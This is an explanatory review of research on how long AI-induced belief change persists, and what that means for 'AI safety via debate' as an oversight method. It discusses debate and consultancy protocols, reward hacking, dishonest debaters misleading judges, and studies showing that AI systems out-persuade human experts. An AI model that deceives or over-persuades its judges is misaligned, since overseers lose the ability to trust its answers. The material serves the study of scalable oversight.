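# How long AI-induced belief change lasts, and what it means for oversight by debate

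## What do lasting belief change and oversight by debate mean?

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems. Two systems argue over the answer to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, decides which of them is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed it as a way to train systems that know more than the people who check them. Separate research measures how much a conversation with an AI system changes people's beliefs, and how much of that change remains weeks or months later. This research is relevant to debate because the debaters are trying to change the judge's mind.

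One question in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) was what the United States did about supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. Human judges chose between two statements. The true one was that the government banned such flights, constraining an existing market. The false one was that it paid for exploratory research and gave up when the technology proved unviable. Each judge picked a statement, gave a confidence from 0 to 100, and then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, with three turns a side and about 100 words a turn. One debater pointed to Concorde, in commercial service from 1976, and to an American ban of 1973. The other argued that the research had never produced a reliable aircraft, so there was nothing to ban. After reading the debate, the judge chose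 again.

Suppose this judge arrived thinking supersonic airliners had never worked, read about Concorde, and switched to the true statement. If asked the same question a month later, the judge may still hold the new view or may have returned to the old one. Or suppose the judge started out right and the second debater talked them out of it. Would that mistake last as long as the correction would have? The month's delay is hypothetical, since Carro and colleagues collected both answers in one session.

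### Why people may need help to supervise AI

Developers often train language models on human judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and the first model is trained to produce outputs that the second scores highly. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if people cannot tell true outputs from false ones, this training rewards whatever sounds true.

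Irving and colleagues rank tasks by how much a person can contribute. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a picture. There are other tasks a person cannot perform but can recognise when done well. For example, nobody can steer an oddly jointed robot through a backflip by hand, but anyone can see whether it landed one. In still harder tasks, an answer can have flaws too subtle for the person to find. A second AI system could point out a flaw, but its criticism might also be mistaken and need criticising in turn. In debate, two AI systems carry on this exchange of criticisms in front of a judge.

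Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists five bottlenecks in human supervision: missing expertise, biased and context-sensitive judgement, contested values, limited attention, and weak reasoning about what would have happened otherwise. The list does not include how long a judgement lasts. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that there is no documented case of a leading AI lab using scalable oversight schemes in production.

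### The debate game

In its simplest form, the game that Irving and colleagues describe has five steps.

1. Both systems see a question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which system wins.
5. The winner gains what the loser loses, and each system trains to win as often as it can.

The two answers need not differ. Irving and colleagues let both systems defend the same answer so that neither has to lie. Experimenters usually assign opposing answers, one of them true, so they can count how often the judge picks the true one.

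*AI Safety via Debate* gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge's opinion may flip at each step, because Bali looks obviously right to a judge who has forgotten about the passport, and Alaska looks right to one who has never heard of the expedited service. So the debate ends when one debater sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind and resigns, rather than when the judge feels certain.

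A short debate can settle a large question because it follows only one line of argument. Suppose Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are below some enormous number, and Bob says she is wrong. She must then give a count for each half of the range, and Bob picks the half whose count he thinks is wrong. They keep halving until a single number remains, and the judge checks whether that number is prime. A range of 2<sup>n</sup> numbers takes about *n* halvings, so the judge does very little work. Irving and colleagues prove more generally that, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to quick computations can settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which covers everything a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. They offer this as an analogy, since human judges are not algorithms and trained systems do not play perfectly.

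Oversight by debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, a dishonest debater will tend to lose to an opponent who exposes the lie, and training should push both systems towards honesty. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting. They worry, among other things, about belief bias, people's tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits what they already think. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) also questions whether the claim holds outside easily checked facts, and whether people can judge debaters who are better than they are at persuading and deceiving.

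The assumption also concerns only a judge who has just read both sides. That judge could still forget a winning refutation sooner than the lie. Irving and colleagues propose asking for the judge's opinion after different statements, on the grounds that debate is failing if the opinion still swings at the end. A delayed verdict, given by the judge days or weeks after the debate, would extend this check beyond the last statement.

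During training, the judge's verdict is converted into a numerical reward. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to play two roles, one solving a mathematics problem and the other attacking the solution. A weaker AI model served as judge and voted eight times on each exchange. Each role's reward was its share of the votes, so if the solver won six of the eight, it received 0.75 and the critic 0.25, before any penalties for format or length. Human judges could also supply these rewards, but their time is expensive. Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most of the debates. After training, the system can answer without a debate.

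### Consultancy, the scheme with one voice

Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy, a comparison without an opponent, to test whether the opponent in a debate helps. A single expert argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge can ask questions before deciding whether to accept it. In their experiments, the experts argued over questions about short stories that they had read and the judges had not. The consultant's length limit was doubled so judges saw as much argument per round as in a debate.

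Michael and colleagues describe consultancy as a worst-case version of training on human feedback. The consultant argues for a wrong answer half the time and does its best to convince the judge, whereas an ordinary model is only sometimes wrong and may sound convincing when it is. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, object that forcing an expert to defend an answer it would not endorse can make the baseline artificially weak, which makes debate look better by comparison. They instead use open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for whatever answer it reached itself. They also distinguish between rejecting a correct answer, which only withholds a reward, and accepting a wrong one, which trains the model to use flawed reasoning.

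In most experiments on AI persuasion, one AI system argues for an assigned position and no one argues the other side, much as in consultancy. Their findings on lasting belief change therefore transfer more easily to a judge who has heard one advocate than to one who has heard two.

### Measuring a changed mind

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the standard method. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on 0-to-100 scales. A computer then randomly assigned them to a human persuader, an AI persuader, or a control conversation in which an AI system chatted about a neutral, non-political topic. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Afterwards, everyone rated the same proposal again.

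The control group is there because ratings move on their own. People answer carelessly, reconsider, or read the news, and some of them drift upwards between two surveys without anybody persuading them. The belief change due to the AI is the movement in the treated group minus the movement in the control group. Call this difference *D*, and write *D*(0) for its value just after the conversation and *D*(*t*) for its value at a later date *t*. The retention ratio is

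*R*(*t*) = *D*(*t*) / *D*(0)

A ratio of 1 means the effect has not decayed, and 0 means none of it is left. Hackenburg and colleagues report this ratio as the share of the effect retained, which was 14% for AI persuaders after five to ten months.

Suppose two groups both start at an average rating of 40. Right after the conversation, the treated group averages 54 and the control group 42, so *D*(0) is 14 − 2 = 12 points. A month later, the treated group averages 49 and the control group 43, so *D* is 9 − 3 = 6 points and *R* is 6/12, or 0.5. Without the control group, the estimate would be 9/14, or 0.64, because drift that occurred in both groups would be counted as part of the AI's effect.

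The example assumes that everyone comes back, but many people do not, which is called attrition. Hackenburg and colleagues invited all their participants to a follow-up survey in September 2026, and of the 4,055 people in their three studies of political attitudes, 2,782 rated the proposals again. Suppose that in the invented experiment the people who returned were the ones the AI had moved least, with a *D*(0) of only 8 points. If their difference is 6 points a month later, it has shrunk by a quarter. Dividing 6 by the 12 points measured for all participants would make the loss look like a half.

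The remedy is to calculate the ratio of the later effect to the immediate effect from the same people, so Hackenburg and colleagues re-estimated the immediate effect among those who returned. This doesn't show whether the effect lasted in people who didn't return. Uneven dropout between groups is a worse problem, because the groups are then no longer comparable, even though people were randomly assigned to them. Hackenburg and colleagues found similar return rates for people who had talked to AI and to human persuaders. They also reweighted the sample and calculated how far selective dropout could have distorted the gap between the two, and the AI still had an advantage.

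The ratio *R* needs careful interpretation even if every participant completes the follow-up. When *D*(0) is small, a point or two of noise can change *R* substantially. *R* can also rise above 1 if the belief change keeps growing after the conversation. Because *R* is a proportion, it doesn't show how many points of change remain. For example, half of a 12-point shift (6 points) is larger than nine tenths of a 5-point shift (4.5 points).

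### Opinions, factual beliefs and verdicts

Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions on policy. A policy question, such as whether airlines should be free to fly supersonic over land, has no correct answer to check against, and informed people can disagree about it indefinitely, so a 10-point shift in opinion is neither progress nor error. Whether the United States banned such flights in the 1970s is a question of fact, and a shift in belief about it goes either towards the truth or away from it. This is why debate experiments mostly use factual questions. Carro and colleagues explain that changing people's political views would not show that a debate had improved their judgement, so it would give no reason to expect a better signal for training honest models.

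A verdict is a choice that a judge makes at one moment, and it does not show how much the judge's belief has changed. In Michael and colleagues' experiments, judges stated a probability for each answer after every round and could stop whenever they liked. Their score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they had given the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round, so reporting honest probabilities gave them the best expected score. If those probabilities are converted into a choice between two answers, the threshold is 50%. A judge who moves from 49% to 51% therefore reverses their choice, while one who moves much further, from 55% to 95%, keeps the same choice.

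Ratings aren't a reliable guide to what people do in other settings either. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that the effects of AI conversations on attitudes were uncorrelated with their effects on behaviour, such as signing a real petition, across fifteen combinations of model and conversation type. Signing a petition is very different from picking the correct answer to a question, but a retention ratio for ratings still doesn't measure how many judges would choose differently a month later.

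### Could time sort good arguments from bad?

One hopeful possibility is that false conclusions fade while true ones last. If so, a judge who believed a lie might recover within weeks, and asking judges again later would be an easy way to catch mistakes.

For that to work, shifts towards true claims and shifts towards false ones have to decay at different rates. Suppose an AI system moves people 10 points whichever side it argues, and a month later they retain 60% of the shifts towards true claims and 20% of the shifts towards false ones. Six points remain for true claims and two for false ones, a retention gap of 0.4 (0.6 minus 0.2). If people retained 40% of both, four points would remain on each side, and waiting would not help separate true claims from false ones.

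A positive gap is easy to confuse with a truth advantage, which means that the AI initially shifts people more when it argues for true claims than when it argues for false ones. Suppose it moves them 12 points towards truths and 8 towards falsehoods, and half of each shift remains after a month. The true side still leads, by 6 points to 4, but only because it started with a larger lead. To find out whether shifts towards truths last better, we have to compare the two retention ratios, which are equal here.

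That comparison requires claims with known answers and participants who return for later questioning. Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants, but their claims were policy proposals, which don't have known answers. Michael and colleagues used questions with known answers, but they showed each judge the correct one as soon as the debate ended, so questioning the judges again a month later would mostly have tested whether they remembered it.

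## How long do opinions changed by AI last?

Opinions that people change after talking with an AI system mostly drift back, though not all the way. In follow-up studies of political opinion, between a third and three fifths of the original effect remained after about a month. In the longest study, about a seventh remained after five to ten months. None of these studies can separate true conclusions from false ones, because they concern policies, candidates and moral judgements.

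### The first two weeks

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), about fifty people gave moral judgements before and after talking with a chatbot that tried to push those judgements in a chosen direction. The researchers scored each person's change on an index that is positive when the person moved in that direction. Right after the conversation, the index averaged 0.087 for the persuasive chatbot and −0.020 for a neutral one, a difference of 0.107. Two weeks later, the averages were 0.158 and 0.030, a difference of 0.128.

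On these figures the effect grew, with a retention ratio of 1.2, but the growth is tiny compared with the uncertainty. The test statistic for the two-week difference implies a 95% confidence interval (the range of values that fit the data reasonably well) from just above zero to about 0.25. The effect could have more than doubled or nearly vanished. There is therefore fair evidence that some of the effect remained after two weeks, but almost none about how much.

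*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), by contrast, found short-term changes after one conversation but no persistent effect on its main outcomes at follow-up. Participants discussed a policy issue with a chatbot that represented either their own political side or the other one, and that either agreed or disagreed with them. Polarization is different from agreement with a claim, so this result is only a loose guide to how belief change fades.

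### After about a month

The best-known one-month figure comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Across three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The model argued for a stance fixed in advance, using one of eight persuasion strategies chosen at random. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and participants rated their agreement on a 0-to-100 scale before and after.

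In the first experiment, the researchers contacted people again a month later. For conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o, 36% of the immediate effect remained in the first of two chats and 42% in the second. In the same experiment, GPT-4o was 2.94 points, or 41%, more persuasive in conversation than through a 200-word message it had written. This implies that the conversation's immediate effect was about 10 points, of which roughly 4 remained after a month.

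*Levers* mostly studies what makes a model persuasive. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to be as persuasive as it could, and extra training aimed at persuasion added as much as 51%. The one-month follow-up covered GPT-4o without this training, so it is unknown whether the added persuasion fades at the same rate. This matters for debate because debate training rewards whatever persuades the judge.

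Preferences between election candidates shifted less to begin with. Lin and colleagues (2025) had voters talk with a chatbot for about six minutes. In the United States, this shifted support by nearly four points on a 100-point scale, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*. Even committed partisans shifted, including Trump supporters who came to view Harris more favourably. When Lin's team contacted participants again roughly a month later, about a third of the shift remained, or a little over one point.

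A larger share of the opinion change lasted in an immigration experiment by Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), described in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They recruited 5,198 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The question was whether immigrants living in the United States illegally should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Some participants discussed it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which introduced itself to some of them as a human and to others as an AI. Others watched a three-minute video in which a teacher talked about gifted students who could not afford college because of their immigration status. A control group watched an unrelated video.

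Everyone then rated three immigration policies on five-point scales, and 3,412 people rated them again five weeks later. The chatbot's effect on the average rating fell from 0.363 scale points to 0.206 (57% remained), and the video's effect fell from 0.349 to 0.196 (56% remained). Whether the chatbot had called itself a human made no detectable difference at either time.

The video's effect lasted as well as the chatbot's, even though the video could not answer objections or adapt to the viewer. On this issue, at least, talking with an AI does not seem to have made the change unusually durable or fragile.

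It is less clear that changed opinions on immigration last longer than the mix of changed opinions in *Levers*. Both chatbot estimates have sampling error, and if the errors are independent, the true retention ratio could be anywhere from a little under 0.4 to about 0.75. The lower end of that range overlaps with the *Levers* results.

### After five to ten months

The study Hackenburg and colleagues published in 2026 lasted much longer. It was also a much harder test of AI persuasion, because the models competed against skilled human persuaders. Its four experiments included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. Three of the experiments concerned ten British policy proposals, and participants were not told whether their partner was a person or a machine.

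The first human persuaders were ordinary survey workers. To find better ones, the researchers held a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants and invited roughly the top tenth. They also hired professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm and 56 competitive debaters. All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and could win prizes of up to £1,000. They still lost to the AI, and 43 of them came back for coaching. They practised against the same AI and could look up what it would have said at any point in their old conversations.

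| Human persuaders | Number | Effect right after (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tournament performers | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems also persuaded a larger share of opponents to support the proposal. Of the participants who initially opposed it, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

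Speed seems to explain most of the lead. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human length and pace, the systems made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters.

Hackenburg and colleagues considered whether opinions formed under such a flood of claims would be shallow and fade quickly. Their follow-up in September 2026 did not support this, although most of the effect had gone. Among the people who returned, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5.

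The AI systems' effect shrank to 14% of its initial size and the humans' to 5%, but these estimates are too uncertain to establish that AI persuasion lasts better. The confidence intervals for the later effects correspond to retention of about 3% to 26% for the AI systems and anywhere up to 26% for the humans. The AI systems also moved people further at the start, so even if both effects had faded at the same rate, the remaining AI effect would have been larger and easier for a survey to detect.

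Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect lasting for months is hard to explain by inattentive answers or by participants saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. This is a persuasive reason to think the remaining 1.9 points were real belief change, but a weaker one for the 11 points that disappeared. If some of the immediate shift was politeness towards a partner who had just spent a quarter of an hour making a case, then the real initial belief change was smaller than 12.9 points, and more than 14% of it lasted.

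The follow-up has weaknesses of its own. The researchers preregistered the original experiments, committing publicly to their plans before collecting data, but they did not preregister the follow-up. The headline figure also combines results from different delays, with a median of ten months for two of the experiments and five months for the one with canvassers.

In the fourth experiment, participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised donations by about 21 pence and the canvassers raised them by about 7 pence. About four and a half months later, participants received another £1 and chose again. This time, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on donations.

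This doesn't show that the effect had vanished. The AI's lead over the canvassers fell from 14.7 pence to 1.4 pence at follow-up, but the interval reached up to 5 pence, so as much as a third of the original lead could have remained. People were also making a new decision at follow-up. A person can still believe that a charity does good work but feel that one gift was enough, whereas a judge who gives a delayed verdict answers the same question twice.

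### The shape of the decay

The table below puts the results that yield a retention ratio in order of delay.

| Delay | Study | What people rated | Right after | Later | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* | Moral judgements (index) | 0.107 | 0.128 | 1.2, very uncertain |
| 1 month | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | UK political issues (0–100) | about 10 | about 4 | 0.36 to 0.42 |
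| About 1 month | Lin and colleagues, 2025 | US candidates (0–100) | nearly 4 | just over 1 | about 0.33 |
| 5 weeks | Chen and colleagues, chatbot | Immigration policy (1–5) | 0.363 | 0.206 | 0.57 |
| 5 weeks | Chen and colleagues, human video | Immigration policy (1–5) | 0.349 | 0.196 | 0.56 |
| 5 to 10 months | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, AI | UK policy proposals (0–100) | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.14 |
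| 5 to 10 months | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, humans | UK policy proposals (0–100) | 7.3 | 0.4 | 0.05 |

The simplest decay curve, in which an effect loses the same proportion of what remains each month, doesn't fit these results. If 40% is left after one month, 16% would be left after two, about 6% after three, and about 0.01% after ten. Even the slower decay that Chen and colleagues found would leave less than 1% after ten months. The 2026 follow-up found 14%, with a confidence interval that goes down to about 3%. But an effect that shrank steadily to 14% over ten months would still be at 82% after the first month, and no one-month study of political opinion has found anything close to that.

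Perhaps the effect fades quickly at first and then more slowly, until what remains hardly changes. Or perhaps the conversations in the 2026 study had more lasting effects from the start. They used newer models and ran for a median of 14 minutes, compared with an average of nine in *Levers*. A survey one month after the 2026 conversations could have distinguished between these explanations, but the researchers contacted people again only once. All the political studies in the table have a single later measurement, so any decay curve has to combine results from different experiments. Before the 2026 study, the longest follow-up of AI persuasion that Hackenburg and colleagues knew of was a two-month study of conspiracy beliefs, which are a different kind of belief.

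Dropout could also move the points. In the immigration experiment, 66% of participants returned after five weeks. If the dropouts had at first changed their opinions as much as the others, the retention ratio for the whole group would be 0.37 instead of 0.57 if they then reverted completely, and 0.72 if they kept their new opinions in full. For the AI in the 2026 study, where 69% returned, the same two extremes give about 0.10 and 0.41. Neither extreme is likely, but the gap between them is as large as the differences between studies that need explaining.

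Dividing one effect by another cancels out the units, so results from a five-point scale and a 100-point scale can go in the same table, but the studies still differ in subject. Chen and colleagues followed up one issue, the 2026 study covered ten that debaters had picked as good ones to argue, and *Levers* covered hundreds. The immigration chatbot argued for cheaper tuition, but the rating combined tuition with two broader questions about financial help and government benefits. Opinions on candidates are also exposed to an election campaign, in which other people are paid to change them back.

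AI models have also kept getting more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than campaign advertisements, with differences between models. The earlier Claude models in the 2025 experiments had only matched human-made videos and advertisements. A larger initial change in opinion does not necessarily last longer, and the most recent conversations with a long follow-up took place in May 2026 or earlier.

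A retention ratio is also an average over people. A ratio of 0.14 could mean that everybody kept a seventh of their shift, or that one person in seven kept all of it and the rest returned to their original opinions. The difference matters when a judge has to choose between two answers. If everybody kept a seventh, most of the judges who had switched sides would probably switch back, except those who had been close to switching anyway. If one in seven kept everything, a steady minority would continue to give the verdict that the AI had talked them into. In the 2026 study, 48% of opponents came round to a proposal, but the average effects at follow-up don't show how many of them stayed converted.

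### Persuasion in ordinary use

Researchers arranged the conversations in all of these experiments. Outside a study, a message has to reach people before it can persuade them, which Chen and colleagues note is often the expensive part. Including that cost, they estimated that a chatbot campaign would spend $48 to $74 per voter persuaded, compared with $100 for conventional campaigning, but that conventional campaigning was much easier to scale up.

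*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, November 2026) reports a field experiment that randomly divided 3,160 participants into three groups. The first group had a chatbot that quietly argued against their existing view on an economic policy, but only when the subject came up naturally. The second had an ordinary chatbot. The third had the ordinary chatbot, followed by a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

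Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary. The one open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no version of the policy question, these effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

Each figure describes opinions at only one moment, and a retention ratio needs two, so the smaller number isn't evidence of rapid decay. The open conversation came after the period of ordinary use. If Kalla measured everyone's opinions at the end, that conversation was fresh while some of the stealth arguments were up to eight weeks old, so fading could explain part of the tenfold gap. But the stealth chatbot also had far fewer chances to argue, since many people can go for weeks without mentioning a given economic policy to a chatbot, and a passing remark during another task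 is a weaker argument than a conversation devoted to the subject. The experiment measures the combined effect of these differences.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger that persuasive AI poses to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an argument. That reasoning doesn't apply to debate, where a judge has agreed to read the arguments and has to decide between them. The judge's position is much closer to that of the people who had the open conversation.

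A working judge might also face the same arguments more than once. In the 2026 study, 14% of the effect of individual conversations remained months after the experiments had ended. Hackenburg and colleagues say it is an open question whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or make it grow. Kalla's eight-week experiment doesn't answer it, since the repeated persuasion there was covert and occasional.

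## Do AI corrections of false beliefs last longer?

About half of the effect of an AI correction remains one to two months later. Changes in political opinion persist about as much or slightly less. The most famous study of AI corrections reported that the effect remained after two months, but the researchers later found errors in their data and had to redo the analysis.

### The best-known result and its correction

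*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, *Science*, 2024) describes an experiment with people who believed a conspiracy theory. They explained why, and GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI, then argued against their particular reasons over three rounds of conversation. A control group talked with the model about something unrelated, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. Everyone rated their belief in the theory from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

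The conversations cut belief by about 20% of its starting level, so someone who began at 80 would end at about 64. Belief fell even among people with deeply entrenched views, and fell slightly for conspiracy theories that the conversation had not covered. In the first of the two studies, the researchers asked people again after 10 days and after two months, and reported that the effect was still there.

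In 2026, *Science* attached an expression of concern to the article, a warning to readers that the journal is looking into a problem. Costello's team had learned that some of the published values were hard to reproduce from the public data. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern*, the team then found that the published analysis had not screened participants as the article described, and that a mistake in merging code had added rows to the public dataset that did not belong there. The researchers sent *Science* a corrected analysis and reported that the results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, Costello said that none of the conclusions would change.

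The researchers released the corrected data in September 2026 as a new version of *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. After the corrected screening, the first study has 748 participants and the second has 1,346. Of these 2,094 people, 2,044 rated their belief both before and after the conversation. The summary still reports a reduction in belief of about 20% and an effect that "remained 2 months later". The detailed results and replacement supplementary materials for the article are in a separate package on Zenodo, a research data archive. A formal correction therefore seems well advanced, but *Science* does not appear to have published one by early December 2026.

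The summary does not give a retention ratio, since "remained" would be accurate whether people had kept nearly all of the change or only a third of it. The two-month result also comes only from the first study, so it covers at most 748 people, including the control group, minus any who did not return for the follow-up.

The evidence for the immediate effect is much stronger. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College, although the article doesn't mention whether they followed up with participants. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* also reports a drop in belief, with the same basic design and a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.0.

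### Antisemitic conspiracy theories after five weeks

*Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* describes a very similar experiment and does report how much of its effect lasted. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, a team that includes all three researchers who wrote the *Science* article, studied 1,224 Americans who believed at least one of six antisemitic theories. Some discussed a theory they believed with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which tried to talk them out of it. A control group discussed the pros and cons of working from home. A third group had the same conversation about working from home and then read a message saying that an AI had identified their belief as a conspiracy theory and that such theories are dangerous.

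The debunking conversation lowered belief by 13.1 points compared with the control group, close to the 16.8 and 12.3 points that the *Science* article originally reported for its first and second studies. The conversation also lowered belief by 9.3 points more than the warning message did. If participants had just been giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted, the message should have worked nearly as well, because it made that answer obvious.

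Between 35 and 44 days later, 896 of the participants rated their belief again. Rabb and colleagues estimate that 49% of the effect was left, with a confidence interval from 45% to 53%. Their method, taken from Lin and colleagues' study of voters, differs from the retention ratio. It pools participants from all groups and uses each person's immediate change to predict their change at follow-up. On this estimate, if two people start with the same belief rating and one drops 20 points further than the other, the gap between them will average about 10 points a month later.

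The method is more precise because it uses the fact that some people never changed their minds in the first place, but it no longer compares randomly assigned groups. A simpler comparison between those groups also showed that the conversation still affected belief at follow-up.

Among people who had the debunking conversation, average belief fell from 82.3 to 67.4 and then rose only to 70.3, so 12.0 points of the 14.9-point drop, or 80%, remained. Rabb and colleagues say that only half of the effect survived. They attribute the lower figure to the control group, whose belief also fell during the delay even though nobody had argued with them.

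They attribute that fall to regression to the mean. Everyone was in the experiment because they had given a conspiracy theory a high rating, and some of those ratings were higher than the person would usually give. When researchers ask the same people again weeks later, the average rating tends to come down.

### Myths about psychology after two months

The same thing happened in a University of Queensland experiment, which provides the clearest two-month figures. For *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, Corbett and Tangen (2025) had 375 people rate 16 false statements about psychology, such as the claim that we use only 10% of our brains. The experiment then targeted the statement each person believed most strongly. One group discussed it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet for three rounds, another read a textbook-style passage of similar length, and a control group chatted with the AI about an unrelated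 topic. The table shows average belief in the targeted myth, from 0 to 100, among people who completed every survey.

| Group | Before | Right after | 10 days | 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI tutor | 91.2 | 52.3 | 50.3 | 57.1 |
| Textbook passage | 92.7 | 62.2 | 63.7 | 66.5 |
| Unrelated chat | 89.1 | 85.4 | 77.7 | 75.4 |

Right after the conversation, belief fell by 38.9 points in the AI group and 3.7 in the control group, so the immediate effect was about 35 points. The effect was 29 points after 10 days and 20 after two months, which gives retention ratios of 0.84 and 0.58.

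The two-month ratio is very imprecise. Corbett and Tangen's confidence interval for the two-month effect runs from 10.3 to 29.6 points, which corresponds to a ratio between about 0.3 and 0.8 even if we treat the immediate effect as exact. Dropout was also uneven, with 20% of the control group and 11% of the AI group lost by two months.

Most of the decay came from the control group, whose belief dropped by another 10 points between the first session and the last. Perhaps the AI group's belief would also have dropped by 10 points without the tutor, in which case 0.58 is the right figure. Or perhaps people in the control group repeated their exaggerated first answer a few minutes later, while the tutor made the AI group reconsider and drop the exaggeration at once. In that case, about 10 of the initial 35 points would have disappeared anyway, and the tutor's real contribution would be 25 points,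 of which 20, or 0.8, survived.

The experiment can't distinguish between these readings. Having participants rate each myth twice before the experiment, some days apart, would remove much of the exaggeration in their first answers. Adding a second control group that gave its first follow-up rating only after two months wouldn't help much, because its first answers would be exaggerated too.

The textbook passage had a smaller effect, which fell from 27 points to 13 over the two months, a ratio of 0.47. Corbett and Tangen conclude that the AI tutor and the textbook converged, because the difference between them was no longer statistically significant at two months. But their estimate of the tutor's lead fell only from 9.8 points right after the session to 8.1 at two months, after rising to 12.2 at 10 days. The interval for the two-month estimate runs from just below zero to 17 points, so the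 lead may have vanished or grown. The study was probably too small to show whether the tutor's advantage wore off.

A lasting correction can still leave people leaning toward the false belief. Two months after talking with the tutor, the average participant had moved 34 points in the right direction but still rated the myth at 57, slightly more likely true than false.

### Does a correction help with the next false claim?

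A person might remember that one conspiracy theory is false without becoming any harder to fool. Similarly, a debate judge might remember the facts about Concorde without getting better at deciding the next question, on a new subject.

Corbett and Tangen found no sign at any follow-up that correcting one myth weakened belief in the other fifteen. They suggest that myths about psychology are isolated errors, whereas conspiracy theories tend to support one another, so doubt about one may spread to the rest.

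Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, looked for this kind of spread after two shootings. They ran one experiment within days of the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, with 472 people who suspected a conspiracy. They ran the other after the activist Charlie Kirk was killed in September 2025, with 1,042 people who suspected one. Some participants talked with Gemini, Google's language model, for about seven minutes. Compared with an unrelated chat, these conversations reduced belief in a conspiracy by 7.0 points in the first experiment and 7.5 in the second. Reading a list of 15 established facts reduced it by less.

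These effects are about half the size of those for older conspiracy theories. Very little was known about the man who shot at Trump, so the AI had fewer facts to offer and more often urged people not to jump to conclusions.

The follow-up surveys covered different events, so they can't show how long the original corrections lasted. About two months after the first shooting, police found a gunman on Trump's property. Among 270 returning participants, those who had talked with the debunking AI had roughly half the odds of believing that the truth about the new incident would stay hidden from most people. A month after the Kirk experiment, 872 people answered questions about an attack on a Mormon church in Michigan, and the earlier conversation made no detectable difference to their beliefs about it. It seemed to reduce belief in other popular conspiracy theories by 3.3 points, but the estimate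 fell to 2.3 points and was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for who had returned.

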